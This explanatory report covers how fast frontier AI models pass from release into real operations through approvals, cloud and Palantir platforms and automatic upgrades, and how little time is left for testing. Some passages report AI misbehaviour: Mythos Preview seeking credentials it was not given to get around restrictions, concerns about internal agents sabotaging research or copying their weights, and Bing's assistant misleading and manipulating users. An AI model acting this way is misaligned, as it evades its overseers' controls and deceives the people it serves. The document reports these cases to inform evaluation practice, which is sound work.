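# From Release to Use: How Fast Frontier AI Models Enter Real Operations, and the Time Left to Evaluate Them

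## The steps between a finished model and its use in real operations

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day, usually a large language model from a company such as Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. Several organizations handle it between the end of training and its first use in a place such as a hospital or ministry. The developer tests it and opens it to customers, cloud companies add it to their services, security officials decide whether it may run, and the organization that wants it connects it to its own files and software. Each step takes time, during which people can look for faults. Some steps have become much shorter since 2020, largely because of AI platforms. These are software that gives an organization access to models along with data connections, permissions, interfaces and logs, so adding a new model can be little more than a change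 of settings.

The release-to-use interval runs from public release, the day a developer opens a model to general customers, to the first operational use in a particular organization. Two organizations can therefore have very different intervals for the same model. Operational use begins when a model's output affects decisions, people or systems in an organization's real work. Announcement, platform listing and security approval can all happen earlier. A developer can announce a model that nobody outside can use yet, a platform can list a model that a given customer has never switched on, and a security official can approve a system before anyone has a task for it.

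### The dates in order

| Date | What happens | Can it come before public release? |
|---|---|---|
| First internal use | The developer's own staff start to work with a version of the model | Yes, and it normally does |
| Outside tester access | Government bodies or private evaluators receive a version to test | Yes, though some testers start later |
| Limited release | The developer opens the model to selected customers | Yes, by definition |
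| Public release | The developer opens the model to general customers | |
| Platform availability | Users can select the model inside a platform they already have | Yes, for customers in a limited release |
| Security approval | An official accepts the risk of running the system | Yes, where the approval covers the platform |
| Connection to data and tools | The organization gives the model access to its files and software | Yes, where the connections already served an older model |
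| Operational use | The model's output affects real work | Yes, at the developer and in a limited release |

Few of these dates have a fixed place in the sequence. Claude Mythos Preview reached the first three but not the fourth. Anthropic described the model in a 2026 system card, the document in which a developer reports a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release. Results during training worried the company, so it kept the first deployable version from its internal coding agents for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen checks. On 24 February it opened the model to its own employees. It also gave the model to outside groups, including government organizations, and then released it to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. This was the first time Anthropic had published a system card for a model without making the model generally available.

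*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien et al.) counts at least six weeks between the model's internal availability and its public announcement, and describes weeks or months of internal use as usual at frontier companies. Employees who write production code with an unreleased model are already using it in operations, so the developer's own release-to-use interval is negative.

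Some evaluators conclude that testing just before release comes too late. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, argues that an AI agent inside a company could sabotage research or copy its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) to outside machines, and that pre-deployment testing does nothing to catch this. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Marius Hobbhahn, head of the evaluation company Apollo Research, as saying that a capable misaligned model would already do harm during training or internal tests.

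The objection applies more to some risks than others. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of large AI developers, treats misuse by people with few resources as a danger that mostly requires wide deployment, which leaves time to test for it close to release. Models that can act autonomously or deceive testers can do damage earlier. Companies can also order testing and deployment differently. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) includes a survey question asking them whether outside safety tests were finished before, partly before, or after broad internal deployment. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all address the risks of internal use.

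Many of these steps can run in parallel. Outside testers can work while the developer's staff use the model, and a cloud company can obtain its security approvals years before a particular model exists. But a few steps must wait for others. Testing a system requires both the model and at least a trial copy of the data and tools, and a US agency cannot run a system until an official approves it.

### What security approval covers

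That approval is the Authorization to Operate (ATO). The glossary entry *security authorization to operate*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines it as a senior federal official's decision to let an information system run and to explicitly accept the risk to the agency, individuals and the nation. An ATO is therefore a judgment about a whole system under agreed security controls, and does not certify that a model answers well.

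The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) is the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, and it lets many agencies rely on the same security assessment. The Defense Department adds Impact Levels, which grade cloud services by the sensitivity of the information they may hold. In the *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* from DISA, the department's information systems agency, Level 2 covers information cleared for public release, Level 4 covers controlled unclassified information, Level 5 adds national security systems, and Level 6 covers classified information up to secret. The DoD (2025) edition specifies that the national security systems at Level 5 are unclassified.

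These approvals apply to the cloud service, and customers can reuse them. AWS, Amazon's cloud company, tells defense customers that its provisional authorization shortens the time they need to assess and authorize their own systems. A model added to an approved service can benefit from approval work finished long before.

The rules for changing an approved service then determine how much new scrutiny the model gets. For years, providers needed the government's permission before making a significant change. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026), announced in February, let them notify agencies instead. The detailed rules followed in June. Under FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026), adding a model to an already approved AI service, without exposing federal customers' data to new services, is an "adaptive" change, and the provider must give notice within 10 business days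 after finishing it. Adding an AI capability that affects federal data differently, for example through a new outside service or training on that data, is a "transformative" change. The provider must give notice 30 business days before starting the work, and notice of the final plans 10 business days before. Providers could adopt the rules from 4 July 2026 and must follow them from January 2027, with grace periods after that.

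Whether a change counts as adaptive or transformative depends more on where the data goes than on how capable the model is. A much more capable model can count as an adaptive change if it runs in the same place as its predecessor. The rules treat a change that alters the service's risk profile as transformative, which might cover such a model, but the provider makes that classification. An agency may therefore receive formal notice two working weeks after a model has gone live, and its staff could already be using the model by then unless the agency's own settings keep new models switched off. Under an earlier pilot version of the rules, FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notifications*, agency officials are expected to account for the risk of such unapproved changes when they first authorize the service.

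### Three kinds of test

A pre-release evaluation examines a model's capabilities and risks. A system test examines the model together with the data, tools and permissions it will have in one organization. A trial with real users adds the people who will rely on the answers. NIST (2025) used a similar division in a pilot programme called ARIA, but tested only finished applications. One level used fixed prompts, another had human testers try to break the guardrails, and the last had people use the application in realistic settings. On a risk scale up to 10, a meal-planning application scored 6.30 on the fixed prompts and 2.80 in realistic use, while the score of an application meant to discuss television series without spoilers rose from 2.29 to 4.29. These are example scores from a small pilot, but they give little reason to think that one kind of test can replace another.

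Testing before release matters because it is the only way to find a dangerous capability while the developer can still decide who gets the model. For example, Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could, on its own, discover and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws for which no fix yet exists) in major operating systems and web browsers, so it restricted the release. After a public release, a customer might have noticed the same ability months later, but attackers would have had the model too.

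Examining the language model could not have revealed a fault in Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, because the error was in the software between the model and the mailbox. Customers had labelled emails confidential and set data loss prevention rules to keep Copilot away from them. Office 365 IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reports that a code error still let the assistant pick up labelled messages in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seemed unaffected. A system test with one labelled message in each folder would have exposed the error, but customers found it in live use and began reporting it on 21 January 2026. Microsoft confirmed the bug, according to Underhill's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* (2026). The notice also appeared on a support site for staff of England's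 National Health Service. The NHS told the BBC, in a report carried by Ada Derana, that the contents of the emails stayed with the people who had written them and that no patient information had leaked.

Software built on a knowledgeable model can also work as designed and still fail the person using it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors and asked them what might be wrong and what to do about it, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home. The models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, and the control group did better than those participants.

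The transcripts partly explain the gap. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out information the model needed. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two thirds to three quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their answer. Exam-style questions did not predict these failures. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about conditions on which its users scored below 20%. Simulated patients, played by another language model, did better than real users, and their results correlated only weakly with those of real users. All three models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the case for including real people in the trial does not depend on those figures.

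These categories overlap slightly within the developer itself. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview found no sign of coherent misaligned goals and ended with a recommendation to go ahead. A few dozen significant incidents then occurred while employees used the model, nearly all with earlier versions, and the check had missed the most worrying kind of behaviour. Anthropic gives several reasons: its automated tests struggled to imitate very long working sessions, the small group of testers could not reproduce the variety of real work, and the one-day limit led everyone to focus on the most blatant failures. The behaviour was also hard to catch because it was rare. The model's attempts to get around restrictions, such as searching for login credentials it had not been given, appeared in less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. If the rate were exactly one in 10,000, a test of 1,000 outputs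 would have about a 10% chance of containing a case.

### Counting the evaluation window

The evaluation window is the calendar time in which somebody could test a model before an organization puts it to operational use, whether or not anyone does. It has two parts:

**evaluation window = (public release − first tester access) + (operational use − public release)**

First tester access means the day testers outside the developer receive a version of the model. The release date cancels out when the two parts are added, so the total is the time from first tester access to operational use. The two parts are still worth separating because the developer decides who may test the model before release, while any customer can test it afterwards with its own data and staff. Most system tests and user trials become possible after release.

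The time available to test a model before it is used can shrink by much more than the time spent testing it. Suppose, as an invented example, that outside testers received one model 30 days before release and a hospital began using it 180 days after release, a window of 210 days. For a later model, the testers get 7 days and the hospital starts 7 days after release, so the window shrinks by 93% to 14 days. If nobody tested the first model during those 180 days because it was waiting for a contract and a signature, testing time fell from 30 days to 7. That is a serious cut of 77%, and the developer would have to fix it. If the hospital had instead spent those six months on a careful trial, the 93% figure would be close to the truth. The dates give only the time available, so the time used for testing has to be counted separately.

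The same number of testing days can cover very different amounts of testing. Anthropic completed about a dozen lines of checking in one day by running them in parallel. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a mostly automated comparison with older models takes days, while testing whether a model removes a specific obstacle to, for example, building a biological weapon can take from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first results look bad. Seven days would be enough for the comparison but might not be enough for the second kind of test. Testers may also have worked on a checkpoint, a version saved during development, and their findings may not hold for the model that customers receive. Some developers let detailed assessments continue during a limited deployment, so the first customers get the model before those assessments are finished.

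The second part of the window also has an upper limit, which the provider sets by retiring old models. Customers who depend on a model must move to another by its retirement date. Suppose, in another invented example, that a new model comes out on 1 March and the provider withdraws its predecessor on 1 September. A customer has at most 184 days to test the replacement, and only one month if it starts at the beginning of August. It could instead switch to another supplier's model, which it would have to test by the same deadline, or do without the service. An organization that runs a downloaded model on its own machines can keep the old version for as long as it likes.

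## 2020 to 2023: from months of review to products on release day

In 2020, a company that wanted to build a product on OpenAI's language model GPT-3 needed OpenAI's approval to use the model and a second approval before customers could use the product. OpenAI had dropped both checks by March 2023, and when it released GPT-4 that month, several companies announced products on the same day. But outside testing of models before release, which barely existed in 2020, grew over the same years.

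### Two checks on GPT-3

OpenAI (2020) opened GPT-3 on 11 June 2020 through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text to a model on OpenAI's machines. The API was in private beta, so outside developers had to request access and OpenAI decided whom to admit. Quizlet, Reddit, Casetext and others had piloted it before the launch, according to VentureBeat. OpenAI (2020) announced on 22 September that it had licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft. By then it had received tens of thousands of applications for access to the API.

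OpenAI gave misuse as one reason for this arrangement. It could not predict what people would do with the model, and it could withdraw API access but could not recall a downloaded model. The second check was a mandatory "production review" before an application went live. OpenAI asked whether the use was one it supported, how open-ended and risky the application was, who would use it, and what the applicant would do about misuse. Software that let anyone generate large amounts of text on any subject was a concern. Approval was easier if a person checked the outputs or if the application limited their length and topic. Because the review dealt with an application and its users, it was closer to a system test than to a model evaluation, although the questions were mostly about the applicant's plans.

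GPT-3 still spread quickly. By March 2021, more than 300 applications were using it and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI figures that VentureBeat reported.

On 18 November 2021, 525 days after the launch, OpenAI (2021) removed the waiting list but continued to review applications. It attributed this to progress on safety, including models that followed instructions better and a free content filter. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) adds that the company had become more confident in its ability to detect and respond to misuse.

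Much of that confidence came from watching people use the model. OpenAI had prepared mainly for risks such as political disinformation, then found and stopped hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. It had also capped the length of outputs to hinder disinformation, but a later pilot study found that the cap had little effect on policy violations. A longer wait before release might not have revealed any of this, which is a good argument for giving a few users access first. But OpenAI was judging its own safeguards and had a commercial interest in admitting more customers. In March 2022, it was still only exploring whether to publish statistics on misuse.

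The review of applications lasted longer. OpenAI's *Introducing APIs for GPT‑3.5 Turbo and Whisper* lists the removal of this review among changes made after six months of customer feedback, and says that better automated monitoring made it possible. The post introduced a model version numbered 0301, which suggests a date of 1 March 2023, so the review probably ended in the preceding six months. From then on, OpenAI relied on catching bad applications after launch. It did not say how long a typical review had taken, so the time saved cannot be calculated.

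The image generator DALL-E 2 went from 200 selected users in March 2022 to sign-up without a waiting list in September, according to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022). That took about six months, compared with 17 months for GPT-3.

### How much testing GPT-4 received

OpenAI began external red teaming, in which outside experts attack a model before its release, with DALL-E 2. The company had made only preliminary risk assessments for GPT-3 and Codex, a model that writes code, according to *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025). The red teaming of GPT-4 was therefore an early and unusually large example of the practice.

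According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and the company began recruiting outside experts to test it that month. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023, 195 to 225 days later, depending on the exact August date. More than 50 experts took part from fields including chemistry, law, cybersecurity and nuclear risk. OpenAI changed the model in response to their findings and had them test it again.

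Outside experts spent only a small part of the seven months testing the model. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen of the testers, reports that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months. For 50 people, that totals 500 to 2,000 hours, and the upper figure is roughly what one full-time employee works in a year. The total excludes testing by OpenAI's own staff.

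Not every tester started in August. According to Sifted, OpenAI approached Paul Röttger, who studied online hate speech, in the autumn. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a survey by miclchen, notes that the public record doesn't show how long each person had access. For later models, the survey, which miclchen compiled with an AI model and partly checked by hand, mostly lists periods of days or weeks.

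The testers also worked on versions that differed from the one OpenAI released. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new machines and acquire money and other resources without human help, and found it ineffective at this. But ARC never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving some problems. Shortcomings in both areas had limited the earlier versions on ARC's tasks. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further for the task). OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could judge the released model reliably. OpenAI staff ran adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, having tested similar versions earlier.

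The long testing period gave OpenAI time to fix problems and have people test the model again. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester, used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent. After he connected the model to scientific papers and a directory of manufacturers, it found somewhere to make the agent. OpenAI collected more training data so that the model would refuse requests about dangerous chemicals. Lauren Kahn, who tested how the model might help in cyberattacks on military systems, told Murgia that its answers became considerably safer over the testing period. A tester with two weeks might have found White's problem too, but OpenAI would have had much less time to retrain the model and check the result.

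Aviv Ovadya, another member of the red team, said in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* that such testing had to go further. OpenAI had also recruited forecasters to predict how the launch would affect competition between AI developers, which it feared could lower safety standards. They predicted that delaying the launch another six months would reduce this danger, but OpenAI released the model in March.

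GPT-4 is weak evidence that long testing was normal before 2023. OpenAI described six months of safety work on one model, and each outside tester spent a few days on it at most. OpenAI said that a member of its later standing network of testers might contribute as little as 5 to 10 hours in a year.

### Bing used GPT-4 before its release

On 7 February 2023, Microsoft unveiled a new version of its search engine Bing with a chat assistant, but did not say which OpenAI model the assistant used. On 14 March, after OpenAI announced GPT-4, Microsoft confirmed that the Bing preview had been running an early version of it, as GeekWire reported. The public had therefore been using the model for 35 days before OpenAI released it and published its system card.

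Microsoft tested both GPT-4 and the Bing assistant built on it before gradually admitting users from a waiting list. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes work on GPT-4 from late summer 2022, including red teaming with OpenAI on the model without added safeguards. Specialists then ran many rounds of tests on the assistant itself, which combined the model with search results and Microsoft's own instructions.

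Users still found serious faults within days. The assistant insisted that false statements were correct and tried to persuade people to leave their spouses, according to Fortune (2023). Other users shared examples of what Search Engine Land's *Bing limits chat sessions* called gaslighting and accidental racism. On 17 February, ten days after the unveiling, Microsoft limited users to five questions per session and 50 per day, according to Reuters' *Microsoft limits Bing chats to 5 questions per session* (2023). Five days later it raised the limits to six per session and 60 per day.

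Microsoft said that very long conversations could confuse the model and admitted that it had not expected people to chat for so long. Only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages, according to a company statement in Windows Central's *Microsoft limits Bing AI chatbot to just 5 messages per topic*. A test team could overlook such a small share, but it would amount to about 10,000 in a million conversations. Anthropic's testers had similar trouble imitating very long sessions when they checked Mythos Preview three years later.

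Bing's release-to-use interval was minus 35 days, because its users had an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI released the model on 14 March. Counting exposure from the release date leaves out the period when the public met some of the best-known failures associated with GPT-4. OpenAI was still testing its launch version a month after Bing's users began talking to the earlier one. The failures may have come from GPT-4, Microsoft's instructions, the search results or some combination of these, and the published accounts do not separate them. Heather Frase, who tested whether GPT-4 could help with crimes, told Murgia that operational testing is necessary because "things behave differently once they're actually in use".

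The preview did some of what a staged release is supposed to do. Microsoft was changing the product daily and restricted the worst conversations within ten days, before opening Bing to everyone in mid-March. But according to TechHQ's *ChatGPT*, Microsoft had aimed to expand the preview to millions of people within weeks, and a preview that large can expose more people to a model than many full releases do.

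### What the launch partners had on 14 March

When GPT-4 was publicly released, ChatGPT Plus subscribers could use it up to a cap, and developers had to join a new waiting list. OpenAI admitted developers gradually because it was short of computing capacity, a different reason from the one it had for limiting access to GPT-3. Image input was still available to only one partner.

Companies with earlier access could announce products immediately, and reports from that week may have overstated their progress. iPhone in Canada's *OpenAI Unveils GPT-4, Set to Power Duolingo Max, Khan Academy* called several of them early adopters, while ETCentric's *OpenAI Announces Official Launch of GPT-4 Multimodal Tech* described most of the same companies as developing products. ITPro's *OpenAI announces multimodal GPT-4 promising “human-level performance”* described some of the companies' work in more detail.

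| Organization | Work with GPT-4 described at launch | Stage the reports support |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Customer support, sales, content moderation and programming | Operational use before release |
| Microsoft | Bing's chat assistant | Public use since February |
| Stripe, a payments company | Summarizing clients' websites, reading documentation, detecting fraud | Some use, extent unclear |
| Morgan Stanley, a bank | Internal chatbot that searches the firm's documents | Test or early use |
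| Be My Eyes, an app for blind and partially sighted people | Virtual assistant | Built, number of users unclear |
| Duolingo, a language-learning app | New subscription tier | Product announced |
| Khan Academy, an education non-profit | Tutor for students | In development |
| Government of Iceland | Preservation of the Icelandic language | Project under way |

Morgan Stanley is the clearest early case from a regulated industry, but accounts of it differ. iPhone in Canada reported that the bank was "using" GPT-4, and ITPro wrote that the bank had found the model an ideal foundation for its chatbot. A headline in ETCentric's list of related articles said that the bank was testing. A pilot with some employees would fit all three descriptions. None of them gives the number of employees with access or the date the chatbot became part of ordinary work, so 14 March, the date of the announcement,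 cannot be treated as the bank's first day of operational use.

The bank had also chosen a task that OpenAI's usage policies allowed. In March 2023 those policies prohibited customers from using OpenAI's models to offer legal or health advice, or for high-risk government decisions in areas such as policing and asylum. An assistant that finds internal documents for staff avoids those uses, though a wrong answer could still mislead an employee.

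Customers without early access had little time to compare versions. OpenAI promised to support the first release of GPT-4 only until 14 June, 92 days after launch. It would move developers to newer versions automatically unless they chose to keep the first release until that date. A developer who waited a month for an invitation had about two months left to use the first release.

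## 2023 to 2025: platforms that make a new model a configuration change

The companies with products ready on GPT-4's release day had received the model early. Platforms have since helped other organizations adopt new models faster. A customer that has already connected its data and obtained approvals can often add one by changing a setting.

Without a platform, an organization had about six jobs to do for each new model supplier. Lawyers negotiated a contract covering how the supplier could use the organization's data. Security staff examined the supplier's systems. Engineers connected the model to files and databases, and set permissions so that it could show users only the documents they were allowed to open. Staff needed an interface, and auditors needed logs of who had asked for what. Little of this work depends on which model the organization chooses, so a platform can do most of it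 once.

| Job | What the customer does once | What remains when a new model arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Signs with the platform and accepts terms for each model supplier | New terms if the supplier is new or the model has unusual conditions |
| Security review | Approves the platform | A review of the change, where the rules require one |
| Data connection | Connects files and databases | Usually nothing |
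| Permissions | Decides who may see and do what | At most, switching the model on for certain users |
| Interface | Builds or adopts applications | Choosing the model from a menu |
| Logging | Sets up records of use | Usually nothing, though somebody still has to read them |

### Cloud services, AIP and the Model Context Protocol

Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure mainly save customers a separate contract and security review for each model developer. Each platform offers models from several developers through a cloud account that a customer may already use for storage and databases, with the same bill, user accounts and approvals. The customer's software specifies the model in its request to the cloud service.

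New models need little preparation on these services. According to AWS's *Document history for the Amazon Bedrock User Guide*, Amazon enabled access to all Bedrock foundation models by default in October 2025 for users with the correct permissions. A company that had given its developers broad permissions must now block the models it does not want. Microsoft lets customers test a new version in a fresh deployment as soon as it comes out. According to ITPro's *Google expands Gemini Enterprise, consolidates Vertex AI services to simplify agent deployment*, Google moved Vertex AI's features into its Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform in April 2026. Other companies still use the old name.

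Palantir, a US data-analysis company with military and intelligence customers, offers the Artificial Intelligence Platform (AIP), which connects models to data that the customer has already organized in Palantir's software. This structure, which Palantir calls an ontology, contains objects such as airports and flights, the links between them, and the actions that users may take. According to Palantir's *Enable AIP features*, AIP is on by default for new customers, but those who joined before 2024 may need to turn it on themselves.

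AIP can reach the same model by several routes. Palantir lists Claude Opus 5.5 as supported through Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and each route has its own geographic and security limits. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna is available to government customers at Impact Levels 2, 4 and 5 through Azure, but only at Levels 4 and 5 through Bedrock. A particular customer may therefore be unable to select a model that is available on AIP.

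The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools and data. An organization runs an MCP server, a program that lists tools in a standard format. One tool might look up a flight, and another might open a repair order. An AI agent, software in which a model chooses and takes a series of actions, reads the list, picks a tool and sends a request. The server carries out the request and returns the result. Because the format is standard, the organization can change the model, or the whole agent, without rebuilding the tools.

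Palantir made an MCP server for its customers' ontologies generally available in June 2026. According to Palantir's *Announcements* (2026), any compatible agent can use it to query data and start workflows without further integration code, and each request runs under the permissions of the logged-in user. A new model therefore has an employee's access from its first day. It cannot open files that the employee cannot open, but it can still choose badly among the actions the employee is allowed to take.

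### When a new model needs no new decision

Customers can receive a later model on AIP without making a new decision, and Palantir extended this to more models during 2026. Under the August version of Palantir's *Enable AIP features*, an administrator had to accept terms for each family of models before enabling it. By November, once an administrator had accepted the terms of one subprocessor (an outside company that provides models, such as OpenAI), Palantir could enable further families that met the conditions of those terms, without any action by the administrator. A new subprocessor still needs separate acceptance, and administrators can switch families off.

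New models in a family could already arrive this way. In July 2026, when a customer asked on Palantir's forum when to expect several models, Palantir replied that GPT-5.6 would roll out to customers who had already enabled OpenAI's models, directly or through Azure, if the provider offered them in the customer's region.

A contract term may have kept one model off the platform. In the same exchange, PellaML pointed out that Claude Fable 5 had been on general release since 9 June and asked whether Anthropic's 30-day data retention requirement explained its absence. Palantir did not answer directly, but said that it applies zero data retention to all models in AIP. If the requirement and Palantir's policy are both described correctly, customers could not have made Fable 5 available under those terms by changing a setting.

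Administrators can delay the use of new models by turning off experimental ones. Palantir's *Model Catalog* describes every model as experimental when it first reaches AIP. Palantir promotes it to "stable" once it meets standards that include enough capacity for production work, compatibility with all AIP applications and availability in many regions. These three criteria, which Palantir does not present as a complete list, all concern whether the model runs dependably. A model could meet them and still give poor answers in a customer's own work.

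Government customers can receive experimental models too. In November 2026, Palantir offered Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen and Carbon as experimental models at Levels 2, 4 and 5, according to its *Announcements* (2026). So an environment's approval to hold sensitive data does not mean Palantir has judged the models offered there ready for long-term use.

When AIP adds a model to its menu, existing workflows keep using their current model until somebody selects the new one. Microsoft's model router can remove that step, because it chooses a model for each request from a changing pool. In August 2026, InfoQ's *Foundry Model Router Expands from Two Regions to 28* (2026) reported that Microsoft had added the GPT-5.6 family and Claude Opus 4.8 to the pool and dropped four end-of-life models. Customers on the default settings received the new pool without redeploying. Claude still required a separate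 deployment before the router could choose it, but GPT-5.6 could start answering customers' live requests before they had tested it on that work.

Customers can prevent this by limiting the router to a chosen set of models, so that it uses a new model only after they add it. Each response also includes the name of the model that produced it.

### Changing one model in a working system

One example in Palantir's *Model deprecation* is a short program that asks GPT-4.5 for the sentiment of each customer review and stores the answers. The platform is about to remove GPT-4.5, so an engineer has to replace it, here with GPT-4.1.

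Palantir first notifies the affected users. A tool called Upgrade Assistant lists the programs and applications that have recently called the old model. It can miss programs that run rarely, such as one that produces an annual report, because they may not call the model during the migration period. Such a program could then fail months later.

The engineer then replaces the model's identifier in one line of the program. The prompt, the source of the reviews and the destination of the answers stay the same. Sometimes the engineer also has to publish a new version of a function and move the applications that depend on it to that version. Palantir (2026) added a way to do this in bulk for automations in July. In November it added a tool that replaces one model with another across all the data pipelines in a project or in a customer's whole installation. The tool proposes a change for each pipeline,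 which somebody has to review and merge.

Upgrade Assistant marks a program as completed when the program has called a different model and has not called the old one for 24 hours. It applies this label whether or not anyone has tested the new model.

The new model can behave differently even though the software around it keeps running. Christos Panagiotidis, a cloud engineer quoted by InfoQ, warns that "API stability and behavioral stability are different things". He lists changes in answer style, choice of tools, reliability of structured output, speed, refusals and patterns of failure.

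Several of these could affect the review program. Its prompt does not list the permitted answers for sentiment. If the old model usually answered "Negative" and the new one tends to answer "Mostly negative, with some praise for the staff", a later step that counts only exact matches for "Negative" will undercount complaints. If the new model refuses to process a review that contains threats, the program will put the refusal in the table where the sentiment should be. Either fault could occur without an error message. Both are hypothetical, but testing the new model on a few dozen old reviews with known answers would probably expose the first.

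Changes in tool use are harder to test because an organization may rely on behavior that nobody wrote down as a rule. For example, an agent that handles refunds might have looked up each order before drafting a payment because the old model happened to work that way. A new model that drafts the payment first may still be acting within its permissions.

The same can happen with how long a model acts on its own. Palantir describes GPT-6.2 Astra as suited to projects such as revising software across several steps, and Gemini 4 Carbon as suited to extended work on demanding tasks. A model that works for longer may finish a job at which its predecessor stopped for help, but it may also take ten actions after a misunderstanding where its predecessor took two. The risk grows with what the agent can change. Palantir (2025) introduced an assistant, AI FDE, that can transform data, manage code and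 alter the ontology with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI. The user's permissions apply whichever model is running. A limit on the number of steps, or a rule that a person must approve certain actions, would also still apply after a change of model, but an instruction in the prompt might not work as well with the new one.

### Security approval that carries over

Claude reached classified US networks in November 2024 through a Palantir environment already approved at Level 6, for data up to secret. Palantir announced that the Claude 3 and 3.5 models had become accessible in AIP on Amazon's cloud earlier that month, and called itself the first industry partner to bring Claude to classified environments. Commercial customers had been able to use Claude 3 Sonnet on Bedrock since 4 March and Claude 3.5 Sonnet since 20 June, so the lag was about eight months for the older model and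 four to six months for the newer one.

The process took time even with an approved environment, and Palantir did not say why. The companies may have been negotiating the partnership, installing the models on an isolated network or finding computing capacity. November 2024 is also only when Claude became available on the platform. The announcement describes what defense and intelligence agencies could do with Claude, such as reviewing documents and finding patterns in data, but names no agency that had begun doing so.

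Palantir supported the announcement with a business example, saying that an American insurer had used 78 AI agents to cut an underwriting process from two weeks to three hours. This is a supplier's claim about an unnamed customer, with no account of how the times were measured. It also covers only how long a task takes once the system is running, so it doesn't show how quickly an organization can start using a new model.

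FedStart lets other software companies run their products inside Palantir's approved environment and rely on its security controls, so they don't have to build and accredit their own. In April 2025 Palantir announced that Anthropic would use FedStart to offer the Claude application to federal staff at FedRAMP High, the strictest FedRAMP level, and at Level 5. Staff would use Anthropic's own product on Google's cloud, whereas in AIP they use Palantir software that calls Claude. Palantir promised access only "in the coming months".

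In February 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency extended Palantir's Level 5 and Level 6 provisional authorizations beyond the cloud to customers' own data centres and "edge" hardware, which can be small enough to fit in the back of a vehicle. Palantir calls the principle "authorize once, use many". Each customer receives the same approval package and no longer has to implement, document and assess the software's security controls at every site. Palantir claims that this significantly reduces the time to an ATO, but gives no figure.

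The customer still needs its own ATO. The package covers software controls, so the customer presumably still has to secure the building, the hardware and the staff. The announcement lists the Palantir products included in the authorization, and none of them is an AI model. An official who uses the package two years later will be relying on an assessment of the environment that cannot have covered the models then running in it.

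### Retirement notices and automatic upgrades

Providers treat a customer who ignores a model's retirement date in very different ways.

Requests to a retired model on Bedrock fail, and AWS's *Model lifecycle* warns that migration is not automatic. Amazon usually gives six months' notice before retiring a model launched there since 7 September 2026, but sometimes 45 days. GPT-6.1 Sol instead follows OpenAI's retirement terms, which allow exceptions for safety or compliance reasons. Models launched before that date get at least six months' notice under AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*. During the notice period, a customer who does not use the old model for 15 days may lose access to it. An organization that has moved to the new model but wants the old one for comparison may therefore need to keep sending the old one requests.

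Six months' notice can still be short for a slow organization. At the end of October 2025, Amazon told users of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to move to Claude Sonnet 4.5 before 28 April 2026. Bedrock had offered the older model only since 24 February 2025. A hospital that started approval and trials that day and took a year to finish them would have had about two months of use before the deadline.

AIP also lets requests fail, but Palantir first runs "brownouts", short planned interruptions that alert anyone still using the old model. A failure is disruptive, and dangerous in some services, but it forces somebody to choose a replacement.

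Microsoft can keep the service running by changing the model. Customers with standard deployments choose when a deployment switches to a new version: when a new default becomes available, when the current version retires, or never automatically. Deployments set never to switch automatically stop working when their version retires. Microsoft gives at least two weeks' notice before a new version becomes the default, and keeps the previous major version available until its retirement date so that customers can switch back.

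An automatic upgrade can move a customer to a different generation of model without any change to the customer's code. Microsoft's schedule, for example, set 1 October 2026 as the retirement date for three versions of GPT-4o and named GPT-5.1 as the replacement. Microsoft may also upgrade a deployment before the new version is separately available in that region. The customer would then have nothing to test locally beforehand, and rules about where data may go could prevent it from testing elsewhere. In Azure Government, by contrast, Microsoft says it does not upgrade a deployment if the replacement is unavailable in the same region and deployment type. Customers who reserve dedicated capacity have to migrate manually.

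Other platforms have made similar choices:

- Google Cloud's *Model versions and lifecycle*, in its August 2025 version, describes names that always point to the latest stable Gemini model. A program that uses such a name changes model whenever Google releases a new stable version.
- UiPath, which sells software for automating office work, switches the models it manages to their replacements on the retirement date. It strongly recommends testing beforehand but does not require it.
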